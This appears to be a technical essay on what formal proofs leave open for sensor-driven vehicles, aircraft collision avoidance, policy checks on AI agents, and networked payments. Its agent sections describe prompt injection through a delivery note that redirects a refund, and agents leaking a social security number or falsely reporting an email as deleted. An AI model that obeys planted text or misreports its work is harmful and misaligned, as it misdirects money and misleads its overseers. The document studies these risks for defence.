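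With camera images, D is usually far smaller than the set of images the camera could produce. A local robustness proof covers only a small ball around one known image x₀, in which the label given by the classifier f must not change:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which each pixel value differs from that of x₀ by at most ε

For a colour image with 150,528 pixel values, each from 0 to 255, and ε = 1, the ball contains up to 3 to the power 150,528 images, all of which would look the same to a person. It does not contain the picture that the camera would take after moving slightly to one side, because shifting the scene by one pixel can change a value next to a sharp edge from 30 to 220.

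*Science of Safe AI* criticises much robustness research for this. The attacks on vision systems that researchers study often stay within such bounds, while the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog and people who alter the scene.

A local robustness proof also doesn't establish that the label is correct. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow in every image in the ball, the property still holds. A person has usually supplied the right label for x₀, but nobody labels the images that arrive while the car is driving. A verifier could confirm that the label is stable in a ball around each new image, but the label could still be wrong. Since a pedestrian is as hard to define by formula as a stop sign, proofs about whole vehicles assume that perception is correct, or correct to within some error.

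### Aircraft collision avoidance with uncertain positions

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has only a few numerical inputs, so it avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers computed the best advice for millions of situations and stored it in a table. The table was too large for aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

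*UR4NNV* (2024) describes the ten safety properties researchers usually verify for these networks. Each specifies a region of inputs and the advice the network may give there. One, for example, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each property covers only a single piece of advice, but whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how they move and on the advice that follows.

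Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under very favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They started from near mid-air collisions, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. Usually within a minute, they found encounters that began at a safe distance and ended in a near mid-air collision.

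In one of these encounters, the aircraft had already left the intruder's path when the networks' advice turned it back. Another shows the effect of the limit on D, because the networks operate only when the intruder is within 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). A fast intruder crossed this boundary and the networks immediately advised a turn, but the slower aircraft still couldn't get out of the way.

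Bak and Tran's proof covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners cruise. It applies to a modified system that rounds positions, speeds and angles before running the networks. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, slightly below that range. So an engineer who assumes perfect sensors and proves all ten properties could still end up with an unsafe aircraft.

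Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined what happens when positions are uncertain. They used HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system that resembles ACAS Xu, and fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their method divides the possible encounters into 74 million small cells. For each cell, a verifier finds all the advice the networks could give there, and equations of motion determine which cells the aircraft can reach a second later. They proved that, with exact positions and fixed turn rates, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, about twice the required separation.

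They then allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, or 500 feet at 10,000 feet. They enlarged each cell by the possible error before using the verifier to find what advice the networks could give there. The calculation took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, depending on the error. The model therefore included flights in which the advice switched back and forth until the aircraft met.

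This shows that the proof for exact positions can't be extended to cover small errors. It doesn't show that a real aircraft would crash, because the method overestimates what can happen and the errors would have to change in an especially unlucky way. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest discouraging or blocking repeated reversals of direction, which worked in their vertical system when pilots' slow reactions had caused a similar problem.

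If the sensor can overstate the distance by up to 5%, raising the braking rule's threshold slightly, to 28.35 m, is enough, because the true distance is then at least 28.35/1.05 = 27 m, as in the original proof. This works because braking is always the cautious choice. A car that acts on the shortest distance consistent with its reading may brake too early, but braking early never causes it to hit the obstacle. When an aircraft can't tell which side the intruder is on, neither turn is the cautious choice.

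In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent design that corrects the networks' own errors, using the original table as the specification. They run each network on every grid point in the table and store the points where it gives the wrong advice. In flight, the software checks this list of exceptions before using the network. The combination agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, but a worse network needs a longer list.

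In the horizontal system, the networks reproduced 99.65% of the table on average. The complete system took up 4.76 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for the table it is meant to replace. It is smaller partly because the test system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and a full version would be considerably larger. The vertical system needed 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the exceptions.

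The guarantee holds at the grid points, but real encounters almost always fall between them. An earlier version of the design, from 2021, covered whole boxes of positions, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. Neither version accounts for inaccurate sensors. If a spoofed satellite signal gives a false position for the aircraft, the software gives the table's advice for that false position.

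### Bounding the errors of a camera

A closed-loop proof must account for what the controller receives at every moment. When the controller relies on a camera, the verifier would have to know which image the camera produces in every situation and in all light and weather. One way to avoid this is to ignore the images and bound the errors in the numbers that the perception software extracts from them.

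Such a bound is a perception contract if it meets two conditions. M(x) is the set of readings that the contract permits when the true state is x.

- Conformance: in every state x and every environment the contract covers, the actual reading is in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever reading in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the vehicle in a set of safe states.

The braking proof already has this structure. It allows any reading up to 1 m longer than the true distance, and the calculation with the 28 m threshold shows that the program is correct for those readings. Conformance means that the sensor's readings stay within that limit. Engineers can test this on recorded data, but they can't derive it from the program.

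Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract while the car is driving. The true state isn't available then, so they reverse the contract by computing, for each reading, all the true states that could have produced it. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these states. If a reading of 40 m in fog could come from any true distance between 31 and 44 m, the car behaves as though the distance were 31 m.

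The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with a car that had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. One neural network detected the vehicle ahead and another detected the lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. When the controllers received the true values from the simulator, all 54 runs were safe. When they received the networks' estimates, 45 runs ended in a collision or outside the lane. All nine safe runs were in clear weather. The researchers had chosen severe fog and rain for the other 45, so 45 out of 54 is a poor estimate of how often such a car would fail in normal traffic.

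The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and these runs took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues also prove that the corrected car is always safe if the contract conforms and their ranking of states by danger is sound. In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, they found moments when the true state was outside the computed set, so the theorem didn't apply.

That explanation is plausible, but probably incomplete. The researchers had learned the sets from about 5,000 readings, and in their test data the true state was outside the set roughly one time in eleven, so violations of the contract probably occurred in some of the 33 successful runs too. The controller also made a large difference. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe runs with the simplest steering method, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks.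 Once conformance fails, the theorem no longer applies, and the amount of harm depends on how well the controller tolerates errors.

A contract that held in testing can also fail in a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how likely this is. They first use recorded runs to build a model that gives each probability as a range, such as a 2–6% chance that the camera misjudges a position by one step. A model checker then computes the highest probability of an unsafe run that these ranges allow. Finally, the researchers collect runs in the new environment and estimate the chance that its probabilities fall within the ranges.

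The result states a confidence level and a minimum share of safe runs, such as "with 90% confidence, at least 95% of runs in the new environment are safe". If the new environment differs a lot from the old one, the stated confidence falls, rather than the guarantee becoming false without warning. The method needs recordings from the new environment that include the true positions, so someone has to drive there and measure them before the guarantee is available.

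### Replacing the camera with a model

The alternative is to give the verifier a model that generates images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses geometry to split a scene into objects, calculate how far each pixel can change as the objects move, and reassemble the image. The method gives sound bounds, but the tests used simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, whose scenes contain a few shapes.

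For realistic scenes, researchers train a neural network to produce the image that a camera would take in a given state. In 2022, Katz and colleagues replaced an aircraft's camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns the state and some random numbers into an image. The random numbers account for differences between images of the same situation, but they have no physical meaning, so we can't tell whether a proof that covers all their values between −1 and 1 also covers conditions such as dusk.

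*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the random numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, each within a stated interval. The proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can compare with the actual weather. The paper's network contains only operations that verifiers handle well, and it reproduced unseen images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

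They tested their verification procedure on an emergency-braking benchmark. In the greyscale version, which uses an existing GAN, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the states unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of them. In the colour version, which had no previously reported verification results, it resolved over 80% of the states using the new camera model. "Resolved" includes regions where the procedure found a run that violates the specification, so these percentages are not the share of states in which the car is safe.

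All these results are about the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained their model on pictures from a simulator and measured how closely it reproduced other pictures from the same simulator. This measures typical accuracy, but the proof would need a bound on the largest difference between a generated image and a real one. They acknowledge that the guarantee carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

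For a car on the road, a perception contract seems a more practical assumption than a camera model, because it concerns a few numbers, such as a distance and an angle, that engineers can check against a more accurate instrument. Checking a camera model means comparing whole images, and most of their details don't affect the controller. The camera model's one advantage is that the verifier analyses the perception network itself and can find which images make it fail.

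### Checks, signatures and wider bounds

Range checks take little computation and catch readings such as −40 m, but they miss a reading of 33 m when the true distance is 28 m. Plausibility checks catch more by comparing each reading with earlier ones. At 20 m/s, the car gets 2 m closer to a stationary obstacle every 0.1 s. If the sensor reports at that interval and is never wrong by more than 1 m, each reading must be between 0 and 4 m shorter than the last.

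If the error jumps from 0 to 5 m, the reported distance rises by 3 m and the check fails. If the error grows by 0.5 m with each reading, the reported distance falls by 1.5 m each time, which passes the check. After one second, the sensor is 5 m out. A sensor that has been 5 m out since the car started also passes. Detecting a constant error requires an independent source of information, such as a second sensor of a different kind.

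Signatures are useful wherever an attacker could insert or change messages. They protect data only after it has been signed, so the device that holds the key should be as close as possible to the physical measurement. Europe's Galileo satellites sign their navigation messages, which prevents a spoofer from inventing satellite data. But a receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to calculate its position. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay can shift the calculated position while the signatures remain valid.

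Engineers can also raise the braking threshold to allow for larger errors, as in the earlier example with 34 m. With data up to 0.1 s old, the threshold is 27 m plus the permitted error ε. The table shows the drawback of raising the threshold when the sensor has no error and the data is fresh.

| Permitted error ε | Threshold | Braking starts earlier by | Gap left after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
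| 1 m | 28 m | – | 3 m |
| 5 m | 32 m | 0.2 s | 7 m |
| 10 m | 37 m | 0.45 s | 12 m |
| 20 m | 47 m | 0.95 s | 22 m |

A threshold of 32 m would have prevented the crash at 8 m/s, but the car would have lost a fifth of a second. With a threshold of 47 m, the car also brakes unnecessarily for a pedestrian who is about to step onto the pavement. Julian and Kochenderfer met the same trade-off when they retrained their networks to tolerate small deviations in how fast the aircraft turn. The new networks kept the aircraft further apart but gave advice more often. If unnecessary warnings are frequent, pilots and drivers may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

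A bound that changes with conditions causes less delay than a fixed one wide enough for the worst fog. Miao and colleagues used a changing bound to keep the average delay to 2.8%, with no rescued run taking more than 5.2% longer. But the software then has to estimate its own uncertainty correctly, which isn't necessary with a fixed bound.

Either way, the bound has to come from measurements, and high average coverage can be misleading. If ε covers 99.9% of test readings, a sensor that takes ten readings a second will still produce one outside the bound every 100 seconds on average. These readings are also likely to come in long series during heavy rain.

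Widening the bound works well for moderate errors that engineers have measured. It doesn't work against spoofing, since an attacker can shift a position calculated from satellite signals by many kilometres, and an aircraft that allowed for such errors could never land by satellite. It also fails when the camera misses an object altogether, as happened in one of Miao and colleagues' bad-weather scenes, because the software then has no distance to add a margin to. Engineers could write a contract that permits "nothing detected" even when a vehicle is close ahead, but the car would then have to brake whenever the road looked empty.

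## False facts and untrusted text given to rule engines and AI agents

Engineers can widen the permitted error of a distance, but many software decisions depend on yes-or-no facts, which have no margin to widen. Suppose an online shop has a language-model agent that answers customers and handles refunds. The agent can't transfer money itself. It sends each request to a policy check, and the shop's engineers have proved the following about that check, where the arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and":

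pay → damaged ∧ amount ≤ 200

"Damaged" is an entry in the order's record, and the amount is in dollars.

A customer whose vase arrived intact wants his 180 dollars back, so he steals a warehouse employee's password and changes his order's entry to "damaged". The agent requests the refund, the check reads "damaged" and 180, and the shop pays. The payment is wrong, but the proof is still valid because the formula covers only the entry, not the vase. To conclude that the shop refunds only damaged goods, the engineers would also have to assume that the entry is always true. A digital signature on the entry wouldn't have helped, just as it doesn't help with a faulty sensor.

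A forged entry can't push a single payment above the 200-dollar limit, because the check compares the limit directly with the amount about to be paid and doesn't rely on anyone's claim about that amount. Engineers can also limit total losses by adding a rule that the agent pays out at most 5,000 dollars a day. The check then needs only its own record of past payments, so even someone who forges a thousand entries can't take more than that in a day.

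### How a solver compares two policies

Most policies change over time, and a solver can find out what a change does. Suppose the shop also wants to refund late orders, and someone drafts this condition:

damaged or late and amount ≤ 200

Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so the limit applies only to late orders, and a damaged order can be paid any amount. Ordinary tests may miss this because the draft correctly pays 50 dollars for a damaged order and 150 for a late one, refuses 250 for a late one, and refuses to pay for an order that is neither damaged nor late.

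To compare the versions, an engineer encodes each as a formula over all possible requests r and asks a solver for a request that the new policy allows and the old one forbids:

New(r) ∧ not Old(r)

The solver may first return a late, undamaged order for 50 dollars, which is the change the shop wanted. The engineer excludes such cases by adding "and not (late and amount ≤ 200)". The solver then returns a damaged order for 201 dollars, which reveals the mistake. After the engineer corrects the new policy to "(damaged or late) and amount ≤ 200", no order satisfies all the constraints. This proves that the new policy allows no orders that the old one refused, except late orders up to 200 dollars.

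According to Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), such queries matter more now because AI agents have started to write policies, and an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests so closely that it fails on other inputs. Google therefore released a tool that uses the Z3 solver to prove properties of policies written in its Common Expression Language.

Amazon designed its policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. It has no loops, so software can translate a policy exactly into a formula. In Cedar, the original refund rule looks like this:

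```
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
when { resource.damaged && context.amount <= 200 };
```

Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits. The shop's software tells Cedar whether the order is damaged when it sends the request, and Cedar doesn't check that value. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the verdicts of such automated reasoning are relative to the customer's own rules.

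### What a proof about the policy text leaves open

Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies the same idea to OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in isolated sandboxes. Long-running agents keep needing new permissions, more than people can review. A containment query tests whether everything one policy allows is also allowed by another, so a solver can check that a proposed change stays within what the organisation has approved.

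The proof concerns permissions, which other software has to enforce. According to NVIDIA, each sandbox has a supervisor outside the agent's environment that checks outgoing requests. It can let the agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same interface. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, and inserts them into a request only after it has passed the checks.

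Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports on Nvidia's own test of the system. Agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

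This is encouraging because a mechanical check stopped a mistake that a language model had let through. But the test was small, with nine hours of attacks on one repository. OpenShell may also have rejected the proposal because it was malformed, so the result doesn't show that it would have rejected a well-formed proposal with the same permission.

Even a perfectly enforced policy can't separate safe actions from harmful ones unless its rules distinguish between them. A policy might allow "read" requests to a service on the assumption that they change nothing, but some badly designed services delete records when they receive one. An agent that may read invoices and send messages to an approved address can also send the invoices to that address, unless the policy tracks what the messages contain. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the organisations that deploy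 the agents have to write the rules themselves.

### From natural language to logic

*Formal Verification for Policy Configurations*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (an industry body for cloud software), defines a security policy as a statement of human intent. People usually write that intent in ordinary language, so someone has to translate it before a solver can use it.

Suppose the shop's handbook contains the sentence "We refund customers up to 200 dollars if their goods arrive damaged." The formula above seems to match this sentence, but it applies the limit to each request. A customer with a damaged order worth 600 dollars could ask for 200 dollars three times, and the check would allow all three payments. A solver can't determine whether that is acceptable, because the handbook doesn't specify it.

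*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) separates a verifier's soundness from the fidelity of the formal requirement it uses, meaning how well that requirement captures what the original meant. Soundness can be proved, but fidelity depends on people who understand the requirement. In Tan's framework, an authorised person approves the formal version, and the approval records that decision but is not evidence that the translation is right. Every guarantee in the framework also applies only to valid inputs, and whether earlier steps in the workflow deliver them is a separate question.

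Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, and it passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The stresses calculated later looked favourable, but the rules set beforehand also required evidence that a finer calculation grid would give nearly the same values. This evidence was insufficient, so the workflow passed the question to an engineer instead of accepting the numbers.

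The shop could adopt the same idea by making the formula accept "damaged" only if the record also had a photo and a return scan as evidence. That would make a careless or forged entry harder to use, but the formula still couldn't establish that the photo shows the right vase.

Several products now use language models for the translation itself. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes an open-source project by security engineer Niels Provos, in which users write their rules for an agent in plain English. One language model turns the text into rules, other parts of the system generate test cases and compare the rules with the original intent, and a judge revises them repeatedly. The finished rules allow each action, block it, or send it to a person for approval. Regardless of the translation, the software always blocks access to the rules and audit logs and rejects unrecognized tools.

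This design is sensible, but the comparison with "intent" can't be a proof like those from the earlier solver queries, because one side of it is in English and a person or a model must interpret it. Provos describes the project as early research.

Amazon offers a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, for testing what chatbots tell customers. A language model extracts rules from a company document, and the company reviews them. Language models then translate each question and answer into values for the variables in those rules, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. If a customer writes "the box was crushed but the vase seems fine", a language model has to set "damaged" to true or false before the solver can run its exact check.

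Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the service, which is a best case. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Amazon researchers, reports a related figure of more than 99% soundness on its benchmarks, which it interprets as a near-zero rate of wrongly declaring statements valid. That rate is measured in tests and includes translation errors, so it differs from a solver's soundness. To reduce these errors, the researchers translate each text several times and compare the results, which helps only if the translations don't share a mistake.

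Both numbers come from the company that sells the service. A user also needs to know what share of correct answers the checker approves, because a checker that approved only the easiest tenth could reach 99% soundness and be nearly useless. Neither number accounts for false facts. If the customer claims that an intact vase is broken, a perfect translation still records it as "damaged" and the solver confirms that a refund follows. Amazon's documentation warns that the checks validate whatever text they receive and offer no protection against manipulated content.

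### Correct execution over incorrect facts

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system that takes much of the planning away from language models. An agent picks an approved workflow diagram, fills in details such as which patients it applies to, and starts it. The software then carries out the steps. For a restricted class of diagrams, the design requires a proof that each step delivers what the next one needs. For example, one step in a refund workflow might guarantee a "damaged" entry, which the next step requires before it pays.

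The diagram assigns every step to a lane for the software, an external system, a person or an AI model. The proofs treat results from external systems, people and AI models as assumptions. Morris and colleagues say stale and incorrect data are among the remaining risks and can cause "correct execution over incorrect facts".

In a year-long test at three medical clinics, an early version completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. The other 255 failed mainly for reasons outside the workflow, such as doctors without permission to place orders in certain departments, or duplicated or deleted patient records. One clinic, part of a large organisation with complicated permissions, had 19% of the runs and 71% of the failures.

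These results don't measure how well the proofs work, because the early version had none. They also don't measure how often the system acted on false facts. A run counted as completed when the clinic's record system accepted an order, and the failures in the pilot were those that produced an error message. So a run that ordered an unnecessary test because of a wrong entry in a patient's file could have counted as completed.

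A second example shows how much can depend on the values people enter. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a program that rates the feasibility of each type of attack on an AI project from 0 to 3. A human assessor first inspects files such as build logs and access settings, and scores 62 security controls from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest).

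There are 4⁶², or about 2 × 10³⁷, possible sets of scores. Huang and colleagues divided the verification into 302 solver queries, none of which found a counterexample. They proved four properties:

- All computed levels stay between 0 and 3.
- Every set of scores produces a level for every attack, a property known as totality.
- If several rules match, the program applies the one with the highest feasibility level.
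- Raising a score never raises an attack's feasibility, a property known as monotonicity.

Totality guarantees that there will be an answer, but not that it will be correct. Suppose one control is the only essential defence against an attack, and all the optional defences are strong. If the control is missing, its correct score is 0, which gives a feasibility level of 3. If an assessor mistakenly scores it 3, the feasibility level becomes 0, and all four properties still hold.

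The evaluation illustrates this, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. To see how the results would change if five open-source projects improved certain controls, they set the scores for those controls to 3 and reran the program on the same versions of the software. For KServe, a system for running AI models, the number of attacks at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9. KServe's rating improved only because the input scores changed. Changing the scores is a reasonable way to explore a hypothetical improvement, and the researchers also tested some real changes to the software.

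Monotonicity does help with uncertain scores. If an assessor can't decide between 1 and 2, and one of them is correct, entering 1 gives a feasibility level at least as high as the correct one. A car does something similar when it acts on the shortest distance consistent with its sensor reading. Monotonicity also means that inflated scores can only make a project look safer or leave its rating unchanged, so an auditor should concentrate on high scores. In the refund check, treating a doubtful entry as "not damaged" is cautious for the shop, but some customers with broken vases then won't get refunds.

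### How instructions in retrieved text reach an agent

In the refund example, someone changed a field in a database. With agents built on language models, an attacker may only need to write text that the agent will read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach the model to follow the operator's instructions and ignore commands in emails or web pages, but the input format doesn't enforce this. When the model follows a command hidden in such material, security researchers call it prompt injection.

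Suppose the shop also hosts other sellers, and a dishonest seller adds a sentence to a delivery note telling the agent to send refunds for the order to the seller's bank account. The order really is damaged, and the customer asks for 180 dollars. The agent reads the note and requests a payment to the seller. The policy check allows it because the formula restricts the reason and the amount but not the recipient.

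It would be worse if the agent could edit order records, because hidden text could then get it to enter "damaged" itself. The check would rely on a fact supplied by the agent it is meant to restrict. A solver can rule this out by searching for any request in which the policy lets the agent write to a field that the refund rule reads.

The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. One agent refused to give an unauthorised person a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the same person asked for it. A policy check on what leaves the mailbox could treat both requests alike, provided it recognises that the email contains the number.

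The experiment also showed that agents can create false facts without any forged document. An agent that had no tool for deleting an email reset its local mail program and reported the problem as solved, although the email remained on the server. If another program accepts a false report such as "the customer's photo has passed inspection" as fact, it can apply its rules correctly and still make a wrong payment.

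### Tracking the origin of data

One defence against prompt injection doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, present a system named CaMeL that separates the plan from the text. Applied to the refund, it would work as follows:

1. A language model sees only the trusted request, "refund this order if it is damaged", and writes a short program that looks up the order, finds the customer's account and makes the payment.
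2. If the program needs information from a delivery note, a second model reads the note and returns a value, such as a date. This model can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. A value computed from several others inherits all their labels.
4. Before each action, a policy checks the labels. For a payment, it could require that the account number come only from the customer database.

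The seller's note can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the note. The seller also can't redirect the payment, since an account number from the note has the wrong label.

The note can still affect the outcome if the program bases a decision on it. If the rule is "pay if the note describes damage", a false description leads to a payment, although no value from the note appears in the payment command. Stricter tracking adds a condition's label to everything that depends on that condition. The policy can then block the payment, but it will also block payments based on honest notes, so the shop needs another source of information about the damage.

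Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email, making bank transfers and booking travel. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss of seven percentage points is small for such a strong guarantee, but the average includes some tasks that don't suit this design. For example, if a user writes "do what this email asks", the model responsible for the plan can't write it because it hasn't read the email.

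The performance loss can be much larger when an agent has to react to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planner writes the complete plan, including alternatives for different situations, before the agent looks at any content that an attacker could have changed. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

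The paper also describes an attack that this design doesn't prevent by itself. An attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the agent follows a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the real situation. Similarly, the forged "damaged" entry makes the refund program follow its branch for damaged goods when the vase is intact. Tracking origins prevents untrusted text from adding actions or determining their targets, but someone still has to check whether the facts are true.

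### Checking records, logging origins and asking people

The most direct control is to check each fact against the source that the organisation treats as authoritative for it. In the two-week experiment, an agent detected an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, because the permanent user ID didn't match. The same agent accepted the false name when the impostor opened a new private channel. Software that looks up the user ID before every sensitive action wouldn't depend on the agent to detect the mismatch.

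The shop's check should read the order database itself and ignore the agent's summary. This prevents errors caused by the agent's mistakes or hidden instructions, but not those caused by the stolen password. The shop could also require a matching damage report from the delivery company, so that a forger would need access to two systems. That requirement would delay honest refunds, and the shop would refuse some of them because the driver forgot to file a report. The table compares the controls for four ways the refund agent could go wrong.

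| Problem | Second record | Origin tracking | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password used to enter "damaged" | Helps if the thief can't change both records | Doesn't help, since the database is a trusted source | Helps if the person sees other evidence |
| Delivery note names another bank account | Helps if the check looks up the account | Helps | Helps if the person compares the accounts |
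| Agent falsely reports that it inspected a photo | Helps if the record comes from another system | Helps if the policy rejects facts from the agent | Helps if the person opens the photo |
| Formula allows three refunds for one order | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps if the person sees earlier refunds |

A log of where each fact came from reduces the work after a wrong payment, though it doesn't prevent one. If the shop discovers on Friday that someone stole a warehouse password on Tuesday, it can list every refund that relied on entries from that account. The agent must not be able to change this log, which is why IronCurtain blocks access to its audit logs. The log should also distinguish people from the agents that act for them. Biometric Update describes an IBM design that records the person as the subject of an action and the agent as the one that carried it out.

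Human approval is the most flexible control, but people often overestimate it. Tan points out that a recorded approval shows who had authority over a decision, not that the decision was correct. In research that Tan reviews, both novices and experts relied too much on automated systems, and training alone didn't prevent the resulting errors. Explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong.

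An employee who sees only "damaged: yes, 180 dollars" has the same information as the policy check and will approve the same forged entry. To add anything to that check, the employee needs the photo, the customer's message and the order's history. Reviewing 2,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take about 67 hours of work, and people who approve nearly everything soon stop looking closely. It would be better for the software to pay small refunds within the daily limit and ask an employee when the two records disagree, the recipient is new or the order has already had a refund.

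## Lost, late and repeated messages

A shop can have true records, a correct formula and a policy check that nobody can bypass, and still refund the same vase twice. The check runs on the shop's server while the money moves at a bank, and the messages between them cross a network. A braking computer depends on a network too if its distance sensor sits at the other end of the car or on a post beside the road. The proofs about both systems assume that messages arrive complete and in time. Networks violate this assumption in five ways:

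- Loss: a message never arrives.
- Delay: a message arrives later than the proof allows.
- Reordering: a message overtakes an earlier one.
- Duplication: the same message arrives more than once.
- Partition: the network splits into groups of computers that keep running but can't reach each other.

Authentication does not prevent messages from being lost, delayed or repeated. A signed distance reading that arrives half a second late still has a valid signature, and a signed payment request that arrives twice passes the signature check both times. An attacker without the key can record a signed reading of 30 m and send it again when the obstacle is 10 m away. This is called a replay. The sender can include the time in the signed message, and the signature stops the attacker from changing it, but the receiver still has to compare that time with a clock.

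### Two generals

When the shop's server sends the bank a payment request, the bank sends back an acknowledgement. A well-known argument shows that no number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain of what happened.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley. They win if both attack and lose if one attacks alone, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the order to attack at dawn. A can't be sure it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B can't be sure the confirmation arrived, so A confirms the confirmation, and so on.

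Suppose some plan with a limited number of messages always makes the generals act alike, and makes them attack if every messenger gets through. The sender of the last message receives no reply to it, so he attacks whether or not it arrives. Because the generals always act alike, its recipient must also attack whether or not it arrives. The plan therefore works equally well without this message. The same reasoning eliminates the message before it, and eventually all of them. B would then attack without having heard from A, even on days when A had given no order.

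Repetition still helps in practice, because the argument rules out certainty but not high probability. If each messenger has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten copies of an order is one in ten billion. The lack of certainty also matters less when acting on the same message twice does no harm, and engineers can design payment systems so that it doesn't.

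### A refund paid twice

Suppose the policy check approves a refund of 180 dollars for a damaged vase. The bank pays, but its acknowledgement gets lost. The shop's server stops waiting after 30 seconds and can't tell whether the request or the acknowledgement went missing. If it retries, this customer gets 360 dollars, but if it never retries, customers whose requests were lost won't get their money. The proved formula holds for both payments because it restricts each one separately.

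The usual remedy is a unique request key. The server generates a random key for the refund, saves it, and sends it with every attempt. The bank stores each key with the result. If a request arrives with a key already stored, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. The server can then retry as often as needed.

This works only if both sides handle the key carefully. The server has to save the key before the first attempt, because an agent that writes a fresh request with a fresh key after every error will cause a second payment. The bank has to record the key and the payment in a single database transaction. If it pays first and crashes before recording the key, it will pay again on the retry. The bank also has to keep old keys for longer than any server might keep retrying. It should reject a known key that comes with a different amount, since that points to a mistake in the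 shop's software.

If the check counts only confirmed payments, a lost acknowledgement can also let refunds exceed the shop's limit of 5,000 dollars a day. The check should count each refund when the request is sent, and subtract it only if the bank reports that it didn't pay.

Agents can repeat payments even when the network works. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece by the chief technology officer of the software company Diagrid, describes a ten-step workflow that fails at step nine. The simplest recovery is to restart at step one, which repeats every step that had already succeeded. The article recommends checkpoints, which save progress so that the workflow can resume at step nine. According to the article, starting over mainly wastes calls to language models, but if step five was a refund, it also pays the customer again. Checkpoints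 reduce this risk but don't remove it. If the server crashes after the bank has paid but before saving the checkpoint, the resumed workflow repeats the payment, so that step still needs a unique key.

### Agreement without time limits

Suppose the shop keeps its refund ledger on three servers, so that it can keep operating if one crashes. The servers must agree on whether to approve each refund. This problem, called consensus, has three requirements: no two servers decide differently, the decision is one that some server proposed, and every working server eventually decides. The first two are safety properties, and the last is a liveness property.

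Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one server may crash. This is true even if every message eventually arrives, because the other servers can't tell whether a silent server has crashed or is just slow.

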